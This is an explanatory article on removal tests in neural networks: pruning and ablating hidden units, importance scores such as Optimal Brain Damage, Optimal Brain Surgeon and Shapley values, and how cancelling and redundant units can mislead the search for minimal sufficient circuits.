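# Pruning hidden units to find a minimal sufficient subnetwork

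## What removing hidden units is meant to show

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small computing units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, the gap between its output and the right answers. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and a trained network usually has more of them than its task requires. Training does not identify which ones matter. In a removal test, an experimenter ranks the hidden units by importance, removes the least important first and tracks the error. If the error stays low until only a few units remain, those few seem to perform the task, and they are far easier to study than the whole network.

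That inference can go wrong, and a network of five hidden units is large enough to show how.

### A network with one hidden layer

In the simplest case all the hidden units sit side by side in a single layer. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. The network multiplies each activation by that unit's outgoing weight and adds up the results. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the whole thing in one line:

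f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, σ is the nonlinear function, and aⱼ is the unit's outgoing weight. Each hidden unit contributes one term to the sum, so deleting a unit removes its term.

Now take two inputs, x1 and x2, independent of each other and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target, meaning the answer the network ought to give, is x1. Units h1 and h2 both output x1, units h3 and h4 both output x2, and h5 outputs anything at all. The network computes

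0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + h3 − h4 + 0·h5

The two halves of x1 add up to x1, the two copies of x2 cancel, and the zero weight keeps h5 from affecting the output, so the output equals the target on all four combinations of inputs. Training error is the average error on the training examples. Measured here as mean squared error, the squared gap between output and target averaged over the four combinations, it is 0.

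A single unit that outputs x1, with an outgoing weight of 1, would compute the same function. The five-unit network is therefore overparameterised, meaning that it has more units than it needs to represent that function. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) points out that practitioners often use the word for a network with more parameters than training data. The paper uses a different definition for its experiments, in which a "student" network trains on the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. There, the student is overparameterised when it has more hidden units than the teacher. The five-unit network also fits this definition if the teacher has one unit.

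The example is contrived, but less so than it might seem. Theiss and colleagues list two ways to widen a network without changing its function that match the example exactly: adding duplicate groups, whose copies jointly reproduce one unit, and adding zero groups, whose members cancel through their outgoing weights. Duplicates also appeared in a trained network in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), where two student units split one teacher unit's outgoing weight of 10 into 6.62 and 3.38. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found opposition in four large language models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 internal components they tested, 52 move against the one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. This opposition is only partial, whereas h3 and h4 cancel completely.

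### Switching one unit off

Ablating a unit means switching it off in a trained network, or fixing its output, to measure the effect. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) trace the term to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who proposed removing parts of an engineered system to learn what each contributed. They take the idea of ablating neural networks from neuroscience, where surgeons and experimenters removed brain tissue to see which abilities were lost. In their own study, they zeroed random fractions of the weights in chosen parts of three networks that locate and label objects in images. In the oldest network, zeroing half the attention weights in the stage that processes the image lowered its score for locating objects by 39 percentage points. Doing the same to one attention layer in the later stage barely lowered the score.

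For a single unit, the removal cost is the rise in error when an experimenter ablates that unit and leaves the rest of the network as it was. With zero as the replacement for the missing activation, the five-unit network gives these costs:

| Unit removed | What the network now computes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5·x1 | 0.125 |
| h2 | 0.5·x1 | 0.125 |
| h3 | x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| h4 | x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
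| h5 | x1 | 0 |

Without h1, the output is too low by 0.5 whenever x1 is 1. That happens half the time, and half of 0.5² is 0.125. The calculation for h2 is the same. Without h3, the output is too low by 1 whenever x2 is 1, again half the time, which gives 0.5. Without h4, it is too high by 1 in the same cases.

Together, h3 and h4 contribute nothing, since the output is still exactly x1 when both are removed. But removing only one of them gives an error of 0.5, because the other remains. That is the same error as removing all five units, which leaves a network that always outputs 0. Removing units one at a time therefore makes h3 and h4 look like the most important units in the network.

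The separate figures for h1 and h2 instead understate their joint effect. Deleting either unit alone adds 0.125 to the error, but deleting both adds 0.5 rather than 0.25, because the shortfall doubles and squaring it quadruples the error. Units whose effects offset one another, like h3 and h4, are cancelling units. Units like h1 and h2 are redundant, because each contributes something that the other already supplies or could supply. An irrelevant unit, like h5, is one whose removal changes nothing, whatever other units have been removed.

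### Pruning to save and pruning to explain

Ablation measures the effect of removing a unit, and the experimenter can put the unit back afterwards. Pruning removes units or weights permanently, usually many of them in sequence. Most people who prune want a smaller or more efficient network. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers and listed storage, computation and energy among the things that pruning can save. Nearly all the methods follow the same steps: train the network, score its parts, remove those with the lowest scores, retrain the rest to recover accuracy, and perhaps repeat. Many methods shrink networks a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy. But they are judged on those savings and that accuracy, not on whether the remaining units are the ones the original network relied on.

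The other reason to prune a network is to explain it. This aim is nearly as old as pruning itself. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky hoped to understand a network through a trimmed version of it. Researchers disagree about how far the two purposes can share methods. Hütten and colleagues hold that pruning and ablation studies have such different aims that comparing them makes little sense. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) argues that both purposes use the same operation, replacing a unit with something simpler such as a constant, but have different tests of success. A compressed network has to keep its performance on the task, while a simplified network meant to explain the original also has to respond as the original does to interventions on its internal values, such as copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

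Asiaee's account suits the removal test better, because the test removes units in sequence, as a compression method does, but is used to support the kind of conclusion an ablation study supports. This combination also creates the test's main risk, which is that someone can present a pruned network as an explanation when it has only passed the test for compression.

### Sufficient and necessary

A removal test leaves a subnetwork, which consists of the remaining units and their connections. Language model researchers usually call it a circuit. A subnetwork is sufficient if it reproduces the network's behaviour, within a stated tolerance, when everything else is removed. Sufficiency is easy to confuse with necessity, which means that removing the units breaks the behaviour while everything else stays. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures both directly, running the model with only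 the circuit intact to test sufficiency and with only the rest of the model intact to test necessity.

Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as two units in the five-unit network show. With the tolerance set at a mean squared error of 0.15, unit h3 is necessary because removing it raises the error to 0.5. It is far from sufficient, because on its own it outputs x2, which disagrees with x1 half the time. Unit h1 is sufficient but not necessary. On its own it outputs 0.5·x1, with an error of 0.125, and removing it from the full network also gives an error of 0.125, so both results are within the tolerance. The same holds for h2.

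*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example of sufficiency without necessity: a hypothetical model with two identical circuits that run in parallel, which answers correctly if either circuit does. Each circuit is sufficient, so the model can lose either one without harm. An explanation that names only one of them passes the test for sufficiency but leaves out half of what the model does. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) gives an example of necessity without sufficiency, in which a circuit is the only one that performs one step of a longer computation. The computation fails without that circuit, but the circuit can't carry out the whole computation by itself.

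In real models, the necessity and sufficiency tests can pick out sets of very different sizes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits behind the concept of animacy in four language models. The sufficient circuits were often large and spread out, yet disabling only the 20 highest-ranked connections pushed faithfulness, a score for how much of the original behaviour survives, below 0.1 in every model. Someone who ran only the necessity test would have thought the mechanism was far more compact than the sufficiency test indicates.

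A claim that a subnetwork is "necessary and sufficient" should also say which behaviour it is necessary for and which it is sufficient for. Chang and Bergen looked for subnetworks that predict the next word from the current word alone. In Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, they found one that uses 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the model's word tables and whose predictions closely match those of a simple word-pair model (a correlation of 0.959). Removing such a subnetwork badly damages the full model. As Chang and Bergen's definitions make explicit, the subnetwork is sufficient for word-pair prediction but necessary for language modelling in general, so the result doesn't show that such a small part of the network can do what the full model does.

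Removing almost any large set of units does some harm, even if they have nothing to do with the task, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that a circuit is necessary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) corrects for this by also removing a random set of units from outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of component types. It measures necessity as the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is removed instead of the random set, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

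### The choices in a removal test

Two experimenters can run a removal test on the same network and get different answers without either making a mistake, because the result depends on how they set up the test. Blalock and colleagues sort pruning methods by what they remove (single weights or whole units), how they score candidates for removal, how much they cut at each step and how they train afterwards. If the test is meant to explain the network, the experimenter must also choose what value replaces a removed unit's output and how much error to accept.

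A unit's importance score may directly measure how much worse the network performs without it, or it may be a substitute that takes less compute. The choice can change how the units rank. In the five-unit network, ranking by the size of the outgoing weight puts h3 and h4 on top, as the direct measure does. Ranking by how much the activation varies makes h1, h2, h3 and h4 tie, and could put h5 above them all, since h5 may output anything.

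Wang and colleagues replace a removed unit's output with its average rather than with zero, the obvious choice. They argue that zero is arbitrary and that later parts of a network may rely on the unit's average output as if it were a constant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also substitutes averages for everything outside a proposed circuit, to test whether the circuit is sufficient. It then removes the circuit and checks that performance collapses, to test whether the circuit is necessary.

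The order of removal matters because the harm done by removing a unit depends on which others have already been removed. An experimenter who measures this harm once for each of the five units, then deletes them starting with the least harmful, will discard h5, h1 and h2 and be left with h3 and h4, whose joint output is always zero. The experimenter could instead recompute the scores after each deletion, but this takes more computation.

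Retraining the network after pruning changes what the result shows. Suppose h1 is removed and training resumes. Training can raise the outgoing weight of h2 from 0.5 to 1, which returns the error to 0. This shows that one unit can be enough once the weights change, even though none was enough with the original weights. Retraining can also erase the difference in accuracy between good and bad choices of units. When Asiaee pruned part of an image classifier and trained it further, every method ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy, including one that picked units at random.

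The tolerance for error decides what counts as success. If the five-unit network has to match its target exactly, with its weights fixed, both h1 and h2 must stay. At a tolerance of 0.15, h1 is enough. At 0.5, a network with no hidden units also passes. Published circuits rarely match the full model exactly. The one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early language model, keeps 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. *ApproxBrain* (2026) shows how sensitive the result can be to the tolerance. In a walking simulator with wiring constrained by a map of real neural connections, a known circuit of 148 neurons was sufficient at the published tolerance, but no version of it with one or two fewer neurons was. Other circuits of 148 and 149 neurons worked only at a looser tolerance. In another model from the same work, the input and output connections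 alone reproduced most of the response, so a nearly empty circuit passed and the search did no better than random removal. Experimenters therefore need to measure the error of the empty network to judge whether a tolerance is strict enough.

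## Scoring how much each unit matters

Written as a formula, the removal cost of unit i is

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the training error. The cost is negative if the network does better without the unit. Mozer and Smolensky begin with this formula, and most of the scores that came later are ways of getting roughly the same number for less work.

Scoring each unit by removing it takes a separate pass through the training data, so n units and p training examples require about n × p runs of the network. The five-unit network requires 20 runs. VGG-16, an image classifier often used in pruning research, has 4,224 removable filters, so scoring them all this way takes more than four thousand passes through the training images.

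### Estimating the cost from a slope

Mozer and Smolensky's shortcut starts with an imaginary dial on each unit. They multiply unit i's activation oᵢ by a gating coefficient αᵢ before it reaches the next layer, so that a unit j in that layer computes

oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ · αᵢ · oᵢ)

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j and f is the nonlinear function. With αᵢ at 1 the unit works as usual, and with αᵢ at 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. The removal cost is therefore the change in error as the gate closes completely:

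ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1)

Now suppose the gate closes only part of the way, from 1 to some value γ. The change in error divided by the change in the gate is

[E(αᵢ = γ) − E(αᵢ = 1)] / (γ − 1)

As γ approaches 1, this ratio becomes the derivative ∂E/∂αᵢ, which is the slope of the error at the point where the gate is fully open. The approximation is to assume that the ratio stays about the same all the way down to γ = 0. There the denominator is −1, which gives

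ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1

If turning a unit down slightly raises the error steeply, the estimated increase from turning it off is large. This estimate is exact only when the error changes linearly as the gate closes, but it is fast to compute. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the derivative of the error for every weight during training, can compute it for every gate in much the same way, so one forward and backward pass through the data scores all the units together. The gates stay at 1 throughout and add no real parameters to the network.

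Mozer and Smolensky found that the derivative fluctuates strongly during training, so they used a running average instead of the latest value. Each update keeps 0.8 of the old average and adds 0.2 of the new derivative.

They also changed the error function. Suppose t is the target for one example and o is the network's output. With squared error, the estimate for unit i is a sum over examples of

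2(t − o) · ∂o/∂αᵢ

The factor (t − o) is the error remaining on that example. Once the network has learned an example well, this factor is close to zero, so the example hardly counts towards the score, even if the network would do badly on it without the unit. With absolute error, |t − o|, the factor 2(t − o) becomes +1 or −1, so a well-learned example counts as much as a poorly learned one. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained their networks on squared error and scored the units with a separate backward pass on absolute error.

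Their rule-plus-exception test shows that the choice between absolute and squared error can reverse a ranking. The network has four binary inputs, A to D, and its output should be on when A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). With two hidden units, training produces one unit for the rule and one for the exception. The rule unit ought to score higher, since it accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. With absolute error it did, as the rule unit averaged 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17 over 100 training runs. With squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033.

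This is because the network always learned the exception last. If the remaining error were, say, 0.01 on each of the 15 ordinary inputs and 0.2 on the exception, the exception would contribute more error than the other 15 combined.

In the other test, on cue salience, Mozer and Smolensky put the gates on the inputs of a small network with one hidden unit. Input A predicted the target perfectly and was all the network needed. B and C were only partly correlated with the target, and D was not correlated with it at all. These are the averages over 100 runs:

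| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated removal cost | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, so ranking units by weight would make B look fairly important. The slope estimate identifies only A as important, as does the measured increase in error when each unit is removed, which was 5.36 for A and close to zero for the rest. The estimated and measured values differ greatly in size, so the test supports using the slope only to rank units, which is all that Mozer and Smolensky's trimming procedure requires.

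### When the slope is zero

On the five-unit network, the slope of the squared error can't distinguish the units. The output equals the target on every input, so the factor (t − o) is always zero and every unit scores 0, including the two that raise the error to 0.5 when removed. Absolute error works better here. It has a sharp corner at a perfect fit, so it has no single derivative there, but its slope in the direction of closing the gate is 0.25 for h1 and h2, 0.5 for h3 and h4, and 0 for h5. Each slope equals the increase in absolute error from removing that unit.

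The other way out is to keep squared error and use its curvature. A ball at the bottom of a valley is on level ground whether the valley is narrow or wide, but a short step sideways climbs much further in the narrow one. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), developed this idea for single weights. They approximate the change in error, δE, when each weight uᵢ changes by an amount δuᵢ:

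δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ·δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ·δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼ·δuᵢ·δuⱼ

This is a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's value near a point from its derivatives at that point. The gᵢ are the slopes, and the Hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives, which together form the Hessian matrix. Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i, and Hᵢⱼ describes how the effect of changing weight i changes with weight j.

Three simplifications make the formula cheap. Le Cun and his co-authors assume that training has reached a minimum, where the slopes are zero, so the first sum drops out. They ignore all terms beyond the second order, which the expression above already leaves out. And they discard the third sum, treating the effect of several deletions as the sum of their separate effects. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, so what remains is the score

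sₖ = Hₖₖ·uₖ² / 2

The diagonal terms Hₖₖ take about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass, but the full matrix has about 6.5 million entries for a handwritten-digit recognition network with some 2,600 free parameters.

In the five-unit network, removing a unit is the same as deleting its outgoing weight. The curvature for that weight is twice the average squared activation. This equals 1 for each of h1 to h4 because they are on half the time. The scores are 1 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 for h1 and h2, 1 × 1² / 2 = 0.5 for h3 and h4, and 0 for h5. They exactly match the increase in squared error from removing each unit because that error is an exact quadratic function of the outgoing weights, but an exact match isn't guaranteed in deeper networks.

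The discarded third sum contains the information about pairs. Deleting h3 changes its weight by −1, deleting h4 changes its weight by +1, and the cross term for the two is −1. Adding the cross term to the separate scores gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, the true effect of removing both. For h1 and h2 the cross term is +0.25, and the total of 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.5 is also correct.

How much this matters in a larger network depends on how many weights are deleted. Le Cun and colleagues added up the scores of the deleted weights and compared the total with the actual rise in error. The two agreed well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30 per cent of the parameters, and then diverged. One reason they give is that the cross terms become disproportionately important as more weights are deleted. Even so, deleting weights in the order of these scores raised the error much less than deleting the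 smallest weights first.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), put the cross terms back. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also lets the remaining weights change to make up for the one that goes. Its score for weight q is

L_q = w_q² / (2·[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian matrix and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for that weight. The matching adjustment to all the weights is

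δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹·e_q

where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. If the cross terms really are zero, [H⁻¹]_qq is just 1/H_qq and the score reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage. Hassibi and Stork report that the cross terms were large in every problem they examined.

Their clearest case is a network with two hidden units and nine weights, including biases, that computes exclusive-or: its output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They used three methods to delete one weight each, and each method selected a different weight. After the deletion based on weight size, or the one based on Optimal Brain Damage, no amount of retraining by gradient descent brought the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon selected a weight the network didn't need, and its adjustment to the remaining weights restored perfect performance. When they repeated the test from other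 random starting weights, the two simpler methods sometimes selected correctly, while Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

But its score measures the effect of removing a unit after the other weights adjust, whereas the removal cost keeps those weights fixed. In the five-unit network, the Hessian has no inverse because h1 duplicates h2 and h3 duplicates h4. Hassibi and Stork's procedure adds a small constant to the diagonal to make the inverse computable, and as that constant shrinks, every unit's score goes to zero. These scores are correct for the method's purpose, because any one of the five units is dispensable if the rest can adapt. If h1 is removed, the adjustment doubles the outgoing weight of h2. If h3 is removed, the adjustment sets the outgoing weight of h4 to zero (assuming that h5 is not itself a weighted sum of x1 and x2). But because every score is zero, the scores don't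 show which units the trained network uses with its current weights.

### Scoring whole filters

In networks that process images, the natural unit to remove is often a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. The filter's outputs form a grid of activations called a feature map. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) return to using the slope of the error to score filters. For each example, they multiply every activation in the map by the derivative of the error with respect to that activation, average these products over the map and take the absolute value. They then average the results over examples.

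Taking the absolute value keeps the score from vanishing. At the end of training the slopes average out to about zero, which is why Le Cun and colleagues dropped them. On individual examples they are still positive or negative, and Molchanov's group argue that their spread is informative because the error is sensitive to a filter whose slopes vary widely. The method depends on the network still making some errors. In the five-unit network the slope is zero on every input, so taking absolute values changes nothing.

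Removing a filter sometimes lowers the network's error. Molchanov and colleagues ranked VGG-16's filters by how much removing each one changed the error, then removed them without retraining. They kept more accuracy by first removing the filters with the smallest change in either direction than by first removing those that lowered the error most. In their explanation, a large change does some damage to stability even if it lowers the error at first, and these changes accumulate.

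They then compared the quick scores with the measured effects of removing each filter, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For VGG-16 adapted to classify birds, the average correlation within a layer was 0.73 for their slope score, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage, 0.56 for the mean activation and 0.27 for weight size. The slope score was worse at comparing filters in different layers, with a correlation of only 0.14 across the whole network, but this rose to 0.73 after they rescaled the scores layer by layer. On AlexNet, an older classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, the rescaled slope score had a correlation of 0.55 across layers, lower than Optimal Brain Damage at 0.72 and weight size at 0.67.

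A later version, in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), again uses gates like Mozer and Smolensky's. It defines a filter's importance as the squared change in error when the filter is removed, and estimates this by the squared derivative of the error at the gate. On ResNet-101, a much deeper classifier, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the measured importance across all tested layers, compared with 0.587 for weight size and 0.287 for the 2016 score.

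Those figures depend on where the gate sits relative to batch normalisation, a step in ResNets that rescales each filter's output to a standard range. In the smaller ResNet-18, moving the gate from just after this step to just before it cut the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275 for the first set of filters in each block. This is probably because normalisation undoes small changes of scale. Turning a filter down slightly then has almost no effect, even though turning it off removes its signal completely, so the straight-line assumption fails badly.

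A correlation of 0.965 is strong evidence that the score can replace thousands of single removals. It is much weaker evidence about removing many filters together, because the comparison measured only single removals. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) tests that case on MACE-MP, a network that models the behaviour of atoms in materials. The experiment removes increasing shares of the channels in one part of the network and compares the actual change with the sum of the slope estimates from the intact network. The estimates lose accuracy as the share grows, but they stay strongly correlated with the actual changes. Adding up single scores may therefore be a fair guide in some networks, but it can be badly wrong when units cancel each other out, as in the five-unit network.

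### Why large weights can mislead

Weight size costs nothing to compute, and its poor showing on ResNet-101 calls for an explanation. Mozer and Smolensky had listed four reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may have little influence:

- The effects of its connections may cancel one another further on.
- The units it feeds may be near saturation, the flat part of their response where even a large input changes little.
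- Those units may themselves have only small outgoing weights.
- Its activation may be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace it.

None of these shows up in the unit's own weights. They depend on the rest of the network or on the data.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, found in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that some large weights in a trained network make its predictions worse. They studied connections rather than units. They rewrote a one-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters as some 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the direct effect of one interpretable component on another. The components include tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads and predicts. The largest virtual weight leading directly from the token "IN" to a prediction raises the probability that "utions" comes next. In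 the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

They attribute such weights to interference. Because the model has to pass many components through a channel of only 256 dimensions, unrelated components end up connected. Other parts of the model usually outweigh the unhelpful effect of these connections. The "utions" weight affects the output probabilities about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from the same token do.

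One component in the same model illustrates Mozer and Smolensky's first and fourth reasons together. It responds to line breaks, yet its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text. Position information also reaches it through the attention layer, and the two contributions largely cancel, so their sum is nearly constant. For a component that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were the helpful ones. Overall, when Turner and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least estimated effect on the output, the model's loss rose by only about 0.01. Removing the smallest 70 per cent instead did far more harm.

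Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested whether a weight's size predicts its importance in ordinary image classifiers. In this paper, "neuron" means a single weight, not a hidden unit. They ranked the weights once by size and once by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, only about a quarter of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. Two unrelated rankings would share about a tenth, so size was only weakly informative.

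Size mattered more when Chen and colleagues altered many weights together. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. When they zeroed weights and retrained the rest, most of the lasting damage in the larger networks came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1 per cent. They warn that zeroing a single weight in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so the low overlap they found is most trustworthy for the smallest network they tried. Their results fit the view that a few of the largest weights matter a great deal and that size is a weak guide to the importance of the rest. This may not hold for whole units, since each unit has many weights.

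### Choosing units from their activations alone

All the scores so far use either the weights or the error. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) instead score a whole set of units at a time, using only the patterns of activity in the hidden layer, without the correct answers.

The method first reduces each activation to its sign, so that every input produces a pattern of pluses and minuses across the hidden units. Some patterns occur more often than others. Keeping only a few units makes certain patterns indistinguishable, and the method measures the loss by trying to rebuild the original frequencies from the reduced patterns. It does this by sharing the frequency of each reduced pattern equally among the full patterns that match it. The mapping entropy is the mismatch between the true frequencies p and the rebuilt ones p̄:

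S = Σ p(φ) · log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)]

where the sum runs over the full patterns φ. Suppose that two patterns with frequencies 0.4 and 0.1 become indistinguishable. Rebuilding gives each of them 0.25, and the pair adds about 0.096 to S (using natural logarithms). The best set of a given size is the one with the lowest total. For small layers, Mele and colleagues tried every possible set, and for larger ones they used a randomised search.

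The method was tested on student networks with more hidden units than their teachers. When a student had 10 units, five exact copies of each of its teacher's two, the best set of two contained one copy of each. With 25 units copying five, the best set of five also had one of each. So the method can detect duplicates, which scores for single units cannot. Real training leaves the copies slightly different, however, and the method then needed four units instead of two, and 15 instead of five, before its chosen set represented all the teacher's units equally. The extra units preserve small differences in the activations that the task may not require.

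The chosen sets also worked better than random ones in classification. In a network with 30 hidden units that classified handwritten digits as 1s or 7s, the advantage was clearest when between about three and 12 units remained. But random choice is a weak baseline, and Mele's group chose not to compare their method with scores that use the weights or the error, reasoning that those scores use more information. Their results show that activations alone carry some information about which units to keep, but how much they add to a gradient score is still unknown.

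In the five-unit network, a copy of x1 and a copy of x2 have the same statistics. Mapping entropy does not depend on outgoing weights or targets, so the score does not reflect that x2 is irrelevant to the answer. A set that represents the layer well would therefore include a copy of x2.

### Sharing out the credit

A unit's removal cost describes its effect in one setting, with all the other units present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every setting. Imagine starting with no hidden units and adding them back one at a time in a random order. Each unit reduces the error by some amount when it joins, or increases it, and the unit's Shapley value is the average reduction over all possible orders. If v(S) is the reduction in error that a set of units S achieves compared with the empty network, the value for unit i in a network of n units is

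φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, brought this measure to the units of trained networks. Its attraction is that the values always add up to the total reduction in error, so redundant units share the credit for their joint work. The drawback is the number of sets. Five units have 32, but each extra unit doubles the count, so for a network of any size an experimenter can only estimate the values from a sample of orders.

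The table sets the Shapley values for the five-unit network beside the other scores, all with squared error:

| Unit | Size of outgoing weight | Slope at the gate | Removal cost and second-order score | Optimal Brain Surgeon | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | close to 0 | 0.25 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | close to 0 | 0.25 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | close to 0 | 0.25 |
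| h4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | close to 0 | −0.25 |
| h5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.5, the error of the empty network. They split the credit for h1 and h2's joint contribution of 0.5 equally, which is fairer than scoring each unit by how much the error rises when it alone is removed. In the full network, h3 and h4 are mirror images and removing either has the same effect on the error, yet one has a positive Shapley value and the other a negative one. This difference arises because Shapley values also count a unit's effect in incomplete networks, even though the trained network is never in that state. Since x1 and x2 are never negative, x2 is a poor approximation of x1 but no worse than a constant 0, so adding h3 to an empty network leaves the error at 0.5. Adding h4 to an empty network makes the output −x2 and raises the error to 1.5.

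No column of scores shows that h3 and h4 can be removed together. Their Shapley values add up to zero, but so do those of h1 and h4, and removing h1 and h4 raises the error to 0.375. Optimal Brain Surgeon comes closest, because its adjustment after deleting h3 also sets the outgoing weight of h4 to zero. Its score alone does not show this, and is close to zero for h1 and h2 as well.

Finding a cancelling pair by direct measurement requires removing both units at once. The five-unit network has ten pairs to test, while VGG-16's filters form about 8.9 million. Units can also cancel in groups of three or more.

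## What to put in place of a removed unit

The effects of removal given so far for the five-unit network all assume that a removed unit outputs zero. The next layer sums its inputs, so removing a unit always means replacing its activation with some number. Leaving the unit out of the sum is the same as setting it to zero. Other possible replacements are the unit's average activation, its activation on another input, or the constant that does the least damage.

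With a single hidden layer, the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose that the full network matches its target exactly, and that a unit has outgoing weight a, mean activation μ and variance v (the average squared distance between its activation and the mean). Replacing the activation with a constant c then raises the mean squared error by

a² · [v + (c − μ)²]

The v term is the error from losing the unit's variation, and it is the same for every constant. The other term is the error from setting the constant too high or too low, and it is zero when c equals the mean. If the replacement is the unit's activation on another input, picked at random, the error is 2a²v, because the replacement varies as much as the original did.

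The inputs x1 and x2 both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. To include a unit that never varies, suppose also that the target is x1 + 2, and that a sixth unit, h6, outputs 2 on every input and has an outgoing weight of 1. The costs are then:

| Unit removed | Zero | Mean | Value from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 or h2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| h3 or h4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| h5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
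| h6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

### Zero or the mean

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean instead of zero halves the measured importance of h1 to h4 and keeps their order, but h6 goes from being the most important unit to seeming to do nothing. Although the output is 2 too low without h6, the unit carries no information about the input, and a bias could replace it, as Mozer and Smolensky noted about units with nearly constant activation. Zero is the natural choice for finding out what the network can do without a unit, while the mean is better for testing whether the network uses the changes in that unit's activation from one input to the next.

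Replacing a unit with its mean also requires a dataset to average over. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit's output as the output when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value over a stated set of inputs. Suppose those inputs are all sentences that call for a person's name. A unit that signals "a name comes next" is then constant, and its mean preserves the signal. Over general text the same unit varies, and its mean loses most of the signal. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the replacement partly defines the task. In their view, zeros suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include the model's decision to output a name, while means suit one who only wants to know how the model picks the right name.

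Replacing a unit with its mean can mislead when later layers respond nonlinearly. Suppose a unit outputs −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and the next layer uses only the absolute value. The unit is then effectively a constant 1. Its mean is 0, a value it never outputs, so replacing it with the mean disrupts the next layer and makes the unit look important. Copying its activation from any other input would not affect the next layer.

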